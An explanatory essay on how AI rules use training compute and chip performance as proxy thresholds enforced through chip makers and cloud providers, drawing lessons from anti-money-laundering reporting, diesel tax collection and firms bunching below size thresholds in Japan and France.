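# Proxy thresholds and upstream chokepoints in enforcing compute-based AI rules

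## What are proxy thresholds and upstream chokepoints, and why do regulators use them?

Compute-based AI rules use computing power, or "compute", to decide which AI models, chips or customers are subject to legal duties. A regulator may fear that an AI model could help someone design a pathogen or break into computer networks, but cannot test the model until it exists, and by then somebody may already have copied or stolen it. The compute used to train the model is easier to know in advance. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully, and Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can estimate the number of calculations before the run begins from the model's design and the amount of training data.

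An example from outside computing illustrates the main terms. Suppose a town wants to protect an old bridge from lorries that might crack it. A lorry's capacity to damage the bridge is the *regulated property*, which is what the rule exists to govern. It depends on speed, axles and the state of the stone, and no official can measure it at the roadside. The town therefore uses weight as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the regulated property. It sets a *threshold*, the value of the proxy at which duties begin, at 20 tonnes, and drivers of lorries above that weight need a permit. The town has few inspectors, so it orders the local quarry to weigh each lorry and refuse to load a heavy one without a permit. The quarry is now an *intermediary*, a firm that is not the rule's final target but must check, report or refuse on the regulator's behalf. If nearly every heavy lorry in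 the district loads at that quarry, it is also a *chokepoint*, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that control there reaches most users downstream.

AI rules usually aim to regulate something like a model's capacity to cause large-scale harm, and they use a count of calculations or the speed of a chip as the proxy. The intermediaries are chip sellers, data centres and cloud companies.

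Regulators used proxy thresholds and upstream chokepoints in other fields before AI. Heim and Koessler cite two examples of thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess its risks to society once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessors check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they study a site thoroughly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines and banks as examples of intermediaries. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and in some cases deny boarding, while banks must know their customers and keep records under international standards against money laundering.

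A regulator who uses a proxy gives up some accuracy for convenience. Tests of what a model can do track risk better than compute does, but they need a finished model, and nobody knows the number of users until after release. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. Crossing it should require the developer to notify the regulator and study the model more closely, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. The European Commission is similarly cautious about its own figures. It uses training compute to help decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose", but its *General FAQ* says this is "not an absolute rule". The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality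 and capabilities".

### Operations, speed, training and inference

A computer trains an AI model by doing arithmetic, mostly on floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, a chip's performance is the car's speed.

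Heim and Koessler use the A100, an AI chip from the US company Nvidia, as an example. Its top speed is 312 trillion operations per second at a common level of numerical precision, so it could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (10^20 is a one followed by twenty zeros). At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom sustain their top speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost roughly $7 million, and one ten times larger $70 million. These estimates assume a low rental price for a newer chip and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Because cost rises with compute, most universities and small firms could not afford to cross a threshold and so avoid regulation under it, although falling chip prices weaken that protection.

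*Training* is the stage at which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, so that it learns from a body of data. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, such as running a user's question through the parameters to produce an answer. A single answer takes far fewer operations than the training run, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users, inference can eventually take more operations in total than training did.

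*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives a practical reason for attaching duties to training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips and happens before any copy of the finished model exists. A single copy then runs on relatively little hardware, and once the parameters have been leaked or published, nobody can reliably find all the copies.

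The count of operations is useful to regulators only if it is connected with danger. That connection rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as developers use more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

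### The supply chain and where each rule applies

Computing power reaches an AI developer through a long series of firms. A chip designer such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Other firms package and test the chips, server makers build them into computers, and data-centre operators install thousands of those computers with power, cooling and fast network links. A *compute provider*, usually a cloud company or the data-centre operator itself, rents out the capacity. The developer uses it to train a model, which people use through a chatbot or another product.

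US export controls apply to the upper and middle parts of this chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, began controlling exports of advanced chips and the computers that contain them in October 2022. Its rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers the equipment that foundries use, which is further up the chain. BIS then set out extra checks for foundries and for packaging and testing firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

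In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to *remote access*. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, defines this as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. The new duties apply to both the firms that supply the chips and those that hold them after export. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the main control: an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, the US measure of a group of chips' combined speed. BIS also expects the exporter to obtain records of the data centre's *know-your-customer (KYC)* checks, which establish who a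 customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

Rules based on training compute apply further downstream, to the model developer. Compute thresholds mostly don't apply at the last stage, where an employer or a school uses a model. Heim and Koessler argue that the risk of discrimination in hiring, for instance, depends on how people apply a model, so the type of application is a better criterion than compute.

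Leading AI developers are not always independent of their compute providers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want the duties of compute providers to cover internal use, since otherwise a developer could avoid them by using its own data centres. This would close the legal gap, but when the developer and compute provider are the same company, the regulator would be relying on that company's reports about itself rather than a check by an outside firm.

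### Two families of rules, with different aims

There are two kinds of compute-based rules. *Model rules* attach duties to a model based on its training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware rules* restrict chips, or access to them, based on the chips' performance. Applying a model rule requires someone to add up the operations in a whole training run, but an official can apply a hardware rule to a shipment of chips without knowing what they will be used for.

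A computing cluster's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total operations it performs, so a limit on speed is related to a limit on total operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office, used both measures. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The order used a hardware measure for safety oversight, but current US law uses such measures mainly for export control.

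Model rules and chip controls have very different aims. Model rules serve safety oversight by bringing powerful models to a regulator's notice and making developers look for dangers, whatever the developer's nationality. Chip controls are meant to keep computing power from rivals. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of the 2022 controls as slowing the technological advance of geopolitical adversaries, above all in military capabilities. The 2026 rule likewise aims to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power" against US interests, in words quoted by Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The controls do not block all exports, however. Earlier in 2026, BIS moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).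 When it announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS also committed to spreading American technology abroad for legitimate commerce.

Model rules and chip controls therefore have to be judged by different standards. A model rule works if the developers of the riskiest models come forward, test them properly and act on the results. Chip smuggling is evidence against a model rule only if someone uses the chips to train a model that the rule should have covered. A chip control works if the targeted countries end up with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and if the drawbacks are tolerable. Those drawbacks include lost sales and possibly a stronger rival industry. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that the controls speed up China's own chipmaking, along with the reply that China was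 pursuing independence long before 2022. Even a perfectly enforced chip control would not address a dangerous model built by a company in California.

### Four properties that make compute a point of control

Developers also need data, algorithms and talent. Sastry and colleagues rated compute, these other inputs and the finished model on four properties, and only compute rated high on all four. Data and algorithms rated low for detectability, and talent rated low for quantifiability. The finished model rated low for both detectability and quantifiability, but high for concentration of supply, since few firms build the most advanced models. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

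Compute is *detectable* because the hardware is bulky and uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon's cloud business had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs permits and a power connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. Some operators could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and developers might learn to spread training over many small sites. Even after finding a data centre, the regulator needs the operator's records to know what is running in it.

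A good is *excludable* if its holder can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever has one can cut its power or network connection, and while one customer is using it, another cannot. Data and algorithms are less excludable because anyone who has downloaded a file can easily copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But the firm that holds a chip, not the government, has the power to exclude users, so a rule that relies on this power depends on the firm being willing and able to use it.

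Compute can be *quantified* fairly directly. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure, since metrics such as citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Adding up the operations in a training run is harder than counting chips, and Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists.

The last property is *concentration of supply*. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected for 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chip design, and TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced level. ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. Newcomers cannot catch up quickly, although market shares can change, and the controls give rivals a reason to try to catch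 up.

Companies in the most concentrated parts of the supply chain know the least about how chips will finally be used. A foundry makes chips for most of the industry but has little way of knowing who will train what on them years later. A compute provider knows who is paying and roughly how much computing they use, but there are many more compute providers than foundries, in more countries, and a customer turned away by one can try another.

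## When does it work to make intermediaries enforce a rule?

Compute rules are too new to have much of a track record. But for decades, governments have made banks, accountants, employers and fuel wholesalers enforce rules against other people, and legal scholars and economists have studied when this works.

### Gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have been able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without the right to work. A *gatekeeper* in this sense can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to sign a company's accounts, while a whistleblower can only report it.

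Gatekeeper liability is expensive because honest firms must check all their customers to find a few bad ones. On this account, it is worth the expense only if the misconduct is serious and ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it. The gatekeeper must also have too little reason of its own to turn wrongdoers away, since a firm that already refuses fraudsters to protect its reputation needs no new duty. It must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could try other suppliers. The law must also be able to make it detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

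The quarry that weighs lorries for the town easily meets the last two conditions, since it already owns a scale and drivers have nowhere else to load. If a second quarry opened outside the town's jurisdiction, drivers of heavy lorries would go there, and the town would have burdened one business without protecting the bridge. Gatekeeper theory predicts that wrongdoers will move to laxer intermediaries, which is called *migration*, wherever the service is easy to find elsewhere. It also predicts corruption where a wrongdoer can pay the gatekeeper more than it expects to lose in penalties.

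There is some evidence of migration in money laundering, the practice of disguising where criminal money came from. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research co-authored by its economist Alessandro Peri on how anti-laundering rules in one part of the world can inadvertently cause laundering to take hold elsewhere and in other forms. Migration can also happen within a country. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, notes that individuals or franchisees typically own money-transfer shops and may have stronger incentives than bank branch managers to ignore laundering.

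### Regulator, intermediary and target

Kraakman asks about liability, but intermediaries do more than refuse service under threat of a penalty. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, the party whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. The intermediary may monitor the target, supply expertise, tell the regulator how a rule is working, help the target comply, or give outsiders a reason to trust the target. The model also covers private schemes, such as one in which a body sets standards for sustainable fishing and auditors inspect the boats.

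This model puts more weight on what the intermediary wants. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a companion article by the same scholars, stresses that intermediaries have diverse goals, that it matters who selects them, and that using them can lead to problems such as regulatory capture, in which enforcement comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. A firm that cannot influence the regulator may be able to influence an intermediary, such as an auditor. The intermediary can also capture the regulator. If only the intermediary understands the technical details, it can steer the rules towards whatever is cheapest or most profitable for itself.

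Conflict of interest is most obvious when the target pays the intermediary, as when credit rating agencies earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law article on certification, describes repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion against even the most established certifiers, and the rating agencies' failure to assess financial products properly before the 2008 crisis. It contrasts this record with the theory that an agency that depends on repeat business should protect its reputation by rating honestly. A bank that must report its own depositors has a similar but milder conflict, since the depositor is not buying the report.

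An intermediary can also enforce a rule too aggressively. *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners who break the rules. This helps regulators with few resources, but the article warns that a poorly designed system could give firms broad authority without accountability. A bank loses little when it closes an account because of a mistaken suspicion, and the customer may have no hearing or appeal.

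### The $10,000 cash report

In 1972 the US Treasury issued a regulation under the Bank Secrecy Act that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must now file a *currency transaction report* whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed that amount in a single day. The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, and goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that keeps the reports in a database for investigators. The regulated property is the criminal origin or purpose of the money, and the proxy is the amount of cash.

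A customer can stay out of the database by bringing in less cash at a time. Drug dealers do this to hide their income. Other customers dislike giving out personal details. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites interviews in which bank staff described some customers cancelling or splitting large deposits for that reason. The result is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold, which economists call *bunching*.

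The government responded in 1987 by making banks add up related transactions. Someone who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has crossed the threshold, and the bank must file a report if it knows that both deposits were for the same person. Federal law makes it a separate crime, called *structuring*, to break up transactions to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who splits deposits for this purpose commits the crime even if the money was lawfully earned.

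The ban on structuring gave banks a much harder job than adding up cash, because they now had to judge why a customer had deposited $9,000 twice in one week. In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, the *suspicious activity report*, which banks must file when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime, including structuring. Takáts points out that the authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague, because launderers can plan around a precise rule but not around a bank's judgement.

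In each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, banks' suspicious activity reports recorded more than 900,000 suspected instances of structuring, according to GAO. In testimony to Congress for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) said that cash below the $10,000 threshold was among the most common reasons for filing such a report. The proxy has thus created a large category of suspicious behaviour. But many police officials told GAO that the cash report forces criminals to behave in ways that other checks can detect, so the threshold may help catch people who never cross it.

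### Inflation and unused reports

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculates that it would have had to be about $72,880 in 2023 to match its 1972 purchasing power. The rule used to cover sums that few people handled in cash, but it now covers the ordinary takings of grocery stores and petrol stations. Reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation was probably not the only cause, since software also became better at adding up related deposits. But a threshold that kept pace with prices would have cut reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014, and a $20,000 threshold would have cut them by 65% in 2023.

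Investigators open only a small share of these reports. From fiscal year 2014 through 2023, financial institutions filed more than 167 million, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, GAO found that in 2023 alone agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports.

These percentages measure usefulness imperfectly. An investigator can read a report's main details on a results screen without the system recording that anyone opened it, and can download thousands of reports without reading them. More importantly, investigators use the reports mainly as a database, which they search for a suspect's name without reading most of the entries. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 91% considered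 them important to investigations or prosecutions.

Investigators may not need so many cash reports. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, traced an average of only about 35 cases a year to cash reports between 2020 and 2022. Reports from money-transfer businesses seem more useful than most. In 2023, agencies opened nearly 10% of the reports these businesses had filed since 2019, compared with under 3% of those from banks and other deposit-takers.

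GAO recommended that the Treasury reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold or exempting more businesses. FinCEN agreed, but the tax investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously harm their work. The IRS has since defended the current threshold, citing a 98% conviction rate in its cases from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 that used Bank Secrecy Act filings. That figure is weak evidence for the threshold because it covers suspicious activity reports as well as cash reports, and the conviction rate might have been just as high without the smaller cash reports.

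Better data might settle the dispute, but few agencies track what they achieve with the reports. Anthony complains that key statistics on their use, which Congress ordered in 2020, have never appeared. A bill introduced in October 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, but an estimated 76% of the agencies in GAO's survey thought any increase would damage their ability to fight crime.

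Banks add to the surplus by filing reports that aren't required, which takes little staff time. They may exempt some regular business customers from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because an exemption takes more time than filing and carries more legal risk. A bank that wrongly exempts a customer may have to answer to a regulator.

### Why heavy fines can make reports useless

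Takáts built a mathematical model of this problem for suspicious activity reports. He named it after the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms led people to ignore a real one. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank can pay to monitor transfers, which gives it a "high" or "low" signal of how suspicious each one is. The signal is informative but sometimes wrong. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report.

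The bank reports a transfer when the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing:

(chance that the transfer is laundering) × (chance that the government uncovers it) × (fine) > (cost of filing)

If the fine is large enough, the bank will report every transfer, because even one that shows little sign of laundering could be laundering. The government then learns nothing from a report, because the bank reports suspicious and ordinary transfers alike.

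An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering and 900 are legal, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs the bank $10 per transfer, and filing costs $100 per report. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the legal ones, so half of the 180 high signals are correct. Of the 820 low-signal transfers, only 10, or about 1.2%, are laundering.

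Each successful prosecution is worth $20,000 to society. Investigating a transfer thoroughly enough to be certain of the truth costs $10,000. The cost rises with the square of the chance of finding the truth, so a 50% chance costs $2,500. With these figures, the government does best by setting its chance of finding the truth equal to the chance that the transfer is laundering, which is 50% for reported transfers and 1.2% for unreported ones. It prosecutes about 45 of the 100 launderers, almost all of them from the reports.

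The bank's chance of a fine for not reporting a low-signal transfer is 1.2% of 1.2%, or about one in 6,700. Filing a report costs $100, so reporting the transfer becomes worthwhile for the bank once the fine exceeds about $672,000. Takáts's formula gives about $25,500 as the lowest fine that makes the bank monitor properly while the government investigates at these rates. The table compares a fine between these two amounts with no fine and with an excessive one.

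| Fine for a missed case | Bank's response | Reports | Share of reports that are correct | Launderers prosecuted | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monitors nothing | 0 | None filed | 10 | $100,000 |
| $25,500 to $672,000 | Reports high signals | 180 | 50% | 45 | $423,000 |
| Above $672,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | −$10,000 |

With an excessive fine, the government prosecutes no more launderers than it would without any reports, because it knows only that one in ten transfers is laundering. Society is worse off than with no fine, since the bank has still spent $110,000 on monitoring and filing. Takáts proves that an excessive fine is generally worse than no fine in his model, provided that some level of fine can produce the good outcome.

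That proviso depends on the cost of filing. If software cut it from $100 to $1 in the example, the bank would need a fine of about $9,300 to monitor properly, but any fine above about $6,700 would make it report everything, so no fine would produce both proper monitoring and selective reporting. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without reducing the industry's total income. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already increases the bank's risk of being caught.

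### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts finds support for the model in US data from around 2000. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew steeply. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while the estimated amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. These trends fit the model but do not prove it. The September 2001 attacks changed investigators' priorities during the same period, and because laundering is hidden, estimates of it are too rough to rule out a real fall.

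By contrast, in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that official inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. They used confidential records of inspections and reports to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups.

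The Italian result is stronger evidence about how pressure affects banks because it has a comparison group. It is still consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until fines pass a certain level, since the Italian banks may have been below that level. Inspectors can also criticise a bank's methods, while a fine for missed cases punishes only omissions. This suggests that supervision can produce more and better reports, but that very large penalties that apply only to missed cases remain risky.

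The model also leaves out some ways of coping with too many reports. A real suspicious activity report includes a written explanation, so the government learns more than that the bank filed it. Investigators can also search a large database for a particular name, and extra entries do less harm there than in a pile of tips that someone must read one by one. Excess reports do the most harm when officials rely on the reports to identify whom to investigate.

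### Collecting diesel tax from wholesalers

Fuel taxes provide evidence that moving enforcement upstream can reduce evasion. Some US states have collected diesel tax from retailers, and others from wholesalers or distributors further up the supply chain. In the simplest economic models, this choice doesn't affect the price at the pump, because retailers pass the tax on to customers whether they pay it directly or through a higher wholesale price.

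Evasion changes this prediction. If a state charges 20 cents a gallon and retailers evade the tax on a quarter of their fuel, they pay an average of 15 cents a gallon. Competition may then keep the increase in the pump price close to 15 cents. If the state instead collects from wholesalers who cannot evade, the pump price rises by the full 20 cents. Drivers and the industry both pay more, and the state receives the money.

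In *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) tested whether the point at which diesel taxes are collected affects how much of the tax is passed on to consumers in retail prices. They compared collection rules that varied between states and over time, and found that moving collection upstream from retailers substantially raised the share consumers paid. States also received more revenue when they collected from wholesalers.

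The rise in revenue matters because higher prices alone could have had other causes, such as weaker competition between filling stations. If less fuel escaped the tax, one would expect both prices and revenue to rise. The economists still inferred evasion from prices and receipts rather than observing it directly, and a state that moves its collection point may tighten its audits at the same time, which could also reduce evasion. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Point of Collection and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes* (2013) summarizes an earlier version of the study and connects it to the debate over whether to levy carbon taxes on energy producers or users.

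Collecting diesel tax is much easier for a wholesaler than detecting money laundering is for a bank. The wholesaler can calculate the tax from its own sales records without knowing what the driver intends. A bank has to infer a customer's purpose from incomplete information, and a cloud company that must find out what a customer wants computing power for has a similar problem. In Takáts's model, a more accurate signal raises the fine at which a bank starts to report everything, so a regulator can safely set higher fines for an intermediary that has good information.

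## How do people and firms respond to a threshold set on a proxy?

A haulier with a 23-tonne lorry can apply for a permit to exceed the town's 20-tonne limit. If permits are slow or expensive, the haulier can do without one in four ways.

The haulier can actually reduce the proxy by carrying three tonnes less stone. This is lawful and usually what the town wanted, since a lighter lorry does less damage. The haulier can also misreport the weight with a false weighing ticket, which is generally unlawful, although the penalty may be small and perhaps nobody checks. A third option is to split the load between two lorries that each weigh less than 20 tonnes, which is lawful unless the rule adds the parts together or bans splitting done to avoid it, as US law does for cash deposits. Finally, the haulier can move the stone in a way the proxy does not count, such as pulling it with a tractor if the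 rule covers only lorries. This is normally lawful until somebody rewrites the rule.

The legality of a response doesn't determine whether it does harm. Splitting a load between two light lorries that cross an hour apart may protect the bridge, as the town intended. But two cash deposits of $6,000 can contain as much drug money as one of $12,000.

### When it pays to avoid a threshold

In the simplest model, a party above the line moves below it if

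cost of moving below the line < cost of the duties above it

Suppose that firms with 50 or more employees face duties that cost €36,000 a year. A firm loses profit if it stays smaller than the size it would choose without the duties. The loss is small for the first job it gives up and grows with each further one, because the firm gives up its least valuable jobs first. Suppose the yearly loss is €400 times the square of the number of jobs given up.

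| Size the firm would choose without the rule | Yearly loss from staying at 49 | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €400 | Stay at 49 |
| 54 | €10,000 | Stay at 49 |
| 58 | €32,400 | Stay at 49 |
| 59 | €40,000 | Grow and comply |
| 70 | €176,400 | Grow and comply |

If 100 firms would choose each size without the threshold, the 900 that would have had 50 to 58 employees all stop at 49. That leaves 1,000 firms at 49, none from 50 to 58, and 100 at each size from 59 upwards.

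The gap appears because firms take on all the duties at once when they cross the line. Suppose the government instead charged €800 a year for each employee above 49. Cutting one job would save a firm €800 and lose it €400. Cutting a second would save another €800 but lose another €1,200, so every firm above the line would shrink by one employee. That would put 200 firms at 49 and leave no gap. Economists call a jump in cost a *notch* and a change in the rate a *kink*.

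In practice, the gap above a threshold is seldom empty, since some managers don't know the rule and others can't control their numbers so exactly. Firms may also find it cheaper to lie about their size than to shrink. If a false report of 49 employees carried an expected penalty of €2,000, firms that wanted 50 or 51 employees would still prefer to shrink, but every larger firm would do best to lie. Official figures would then show a very large number of firms with 49 employees, although hardly any firm had changed its real size.

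### Heavier cars in Japan

Economists measure bunching by counting the cases near a threshold and estimating how many there would have been without it. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) uses this method to study Japan's fuel-economy standards. The standards set easier targets for heavier cars, which have more trouble meeting a strict one, so weight serves as a proxy for how hard it is to make a car efficient.

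The targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of the two standards in the study, a car just below 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car at 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. Each carmaker had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so it could lower that average by making a car slightly heavier to reach the next step.

Ito and Sallee used government data on all new vehicle models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and counted the models in each 10 kg weight band. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps. This curve is the *counterfactual*, an estimate of how many models each band would have held if reaching a step had brought no advantage. The excess at a step is the observed count minus the count on the curve.

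That subtraction overstates the excess at first. The models in the heap came from lower weights, so the counts at those weights are too low and pull the curve down. To correct this, Ito and Sallee raised the curve below each step until it implied the same total number of models as the data, then recalculated the excess. They repeated this until the figures stopped changing.

At 1,520 kg they found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, an excess of about 285. They estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of all models on the market heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kg on average. The weight gain may have been larger, because they assumed that no model moved up by more than one step.

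A heap can have other causes. People like round numbers, so a heap might appear at 50 employees or 1,500 kg without any legal duty there, and other laws may use the same threshold. The results may also depend on the shape of the counterfactual, which is estimated rather than observed, though Ito and Sallee got similar results from simpler and more complex curves. More convincingly, when a new standard moved the steps in 2009, the heaps moved with them, which a preference for round numbers cannot explain.

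The method can also miss avoidance. A firm that stops growing well short of the line to avoid it adds nothing to the heap. If firms can't control the proxy precisely, they will aim for a safe distance from the line, and the heap may spread out until it looks like ordinary variation.

A subsidy introduced in 2009 provided a further test. Buyers received about $1,000 for a car that met the new weight-based target. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012 and found that most ordinary cars that came to qualify had become both more efficient and heavier. Very small "kei" cars had nearly the same target at every weight, and most of those that qualified became more efficient and slightly lighter. Buyers of kei cars may care more about fuel, but the contrast is what one would expect if the sloping target caused the extra weight.

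The carmakers lawfully made their cars heavier, which was a real change in the proxy, but it worked against the rule's purpose because heavier cars burn more fuel. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee very roughly estimate the cost of that danger at $1 billion a year. The journal version of the study, Ito and Sallee (2018), also concludes that the regulation increased vehicle weight.

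### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing scheme. In the tax data, unusually many firms declare 48 or 49 employees, and the number of firms drops at 50 and stays lower.

*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses such distortions to estimate what the duties cost the economy. It combines data on the whole population of firms from 1995 to 2007 with a model in which more able managers run larger firms. It infers how expensive the duties were from how much they distorted firm sizes, then calculates what France would look like without them. The duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with workers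 losing the most and small firms gaining.

Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the cost differently, as a one-off expense when a firm first reaches 50 employees, followed by a continuing payroll tax. A firm that has already paid the one-off expense has less reason to shrink back below 50.

Both approaches largely assume that the declared sizes are accurate. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared declared sizes with social security records. These records are hard to falsify because employers must list each employee in them and they determine workers' benefits and pensions. When the economists recalculated each firm's headcount from these records, using the tax return's definition, the heap of firms at 49 employees disappeared.

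Most firms' declarations differed somewhat from the records, even far from the threshold, so carelessness explains part of the mismatch. But the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were also unusually likely to understate by exactly one to reach 49, firms with 51 by exactly two, and so on, and traces of this pattern remained more than 20 employees above the threshold. Inaccurate records alone should have produced similar peaks of overstatement among firms just below 49, but there were none.

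Declaring a false size helped firms avoid the duties. The law bases the works council requirement on the number of full-time equivalent staff, which is a different count from the one on the tax return. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but found no jump when they used full-time equivalents from the records. Unions and employees could seldom calculate the legal figure and had to rely on the published declaration. The tax authorities had little reason to check a number that generally did not affect the tax. The economists also read thousands of pages of labour inspectorate reports and found no sign that inspectors verified firm size.

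These findings suggest that the 3.4% estimate is too high, because the cluster of firms just below the threshold was largely due to underreported headcounts. Firms that declared 49 employees grew about as fast as those just above the threshold. Profit per employee was lower above the threshold, at €5,300 a year compared with about €6,400 for firms that declared 40 to 49 employees. But the direct costs of works councils and profit sharing could explain most of that difference, and much of that money goes to workers.

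The duties may still be costly. Firms would have no reason to hide their size if crossing the threshold made no difference to them, and there were some signs that real headcounts changed less from year to year just below it. But some subsidies also end at 50 employees, so the duties may not be the only reason to hide. The data also can't show how hiding affects a firm's growth, because the firms that under-reported had been growing faster beforehand.

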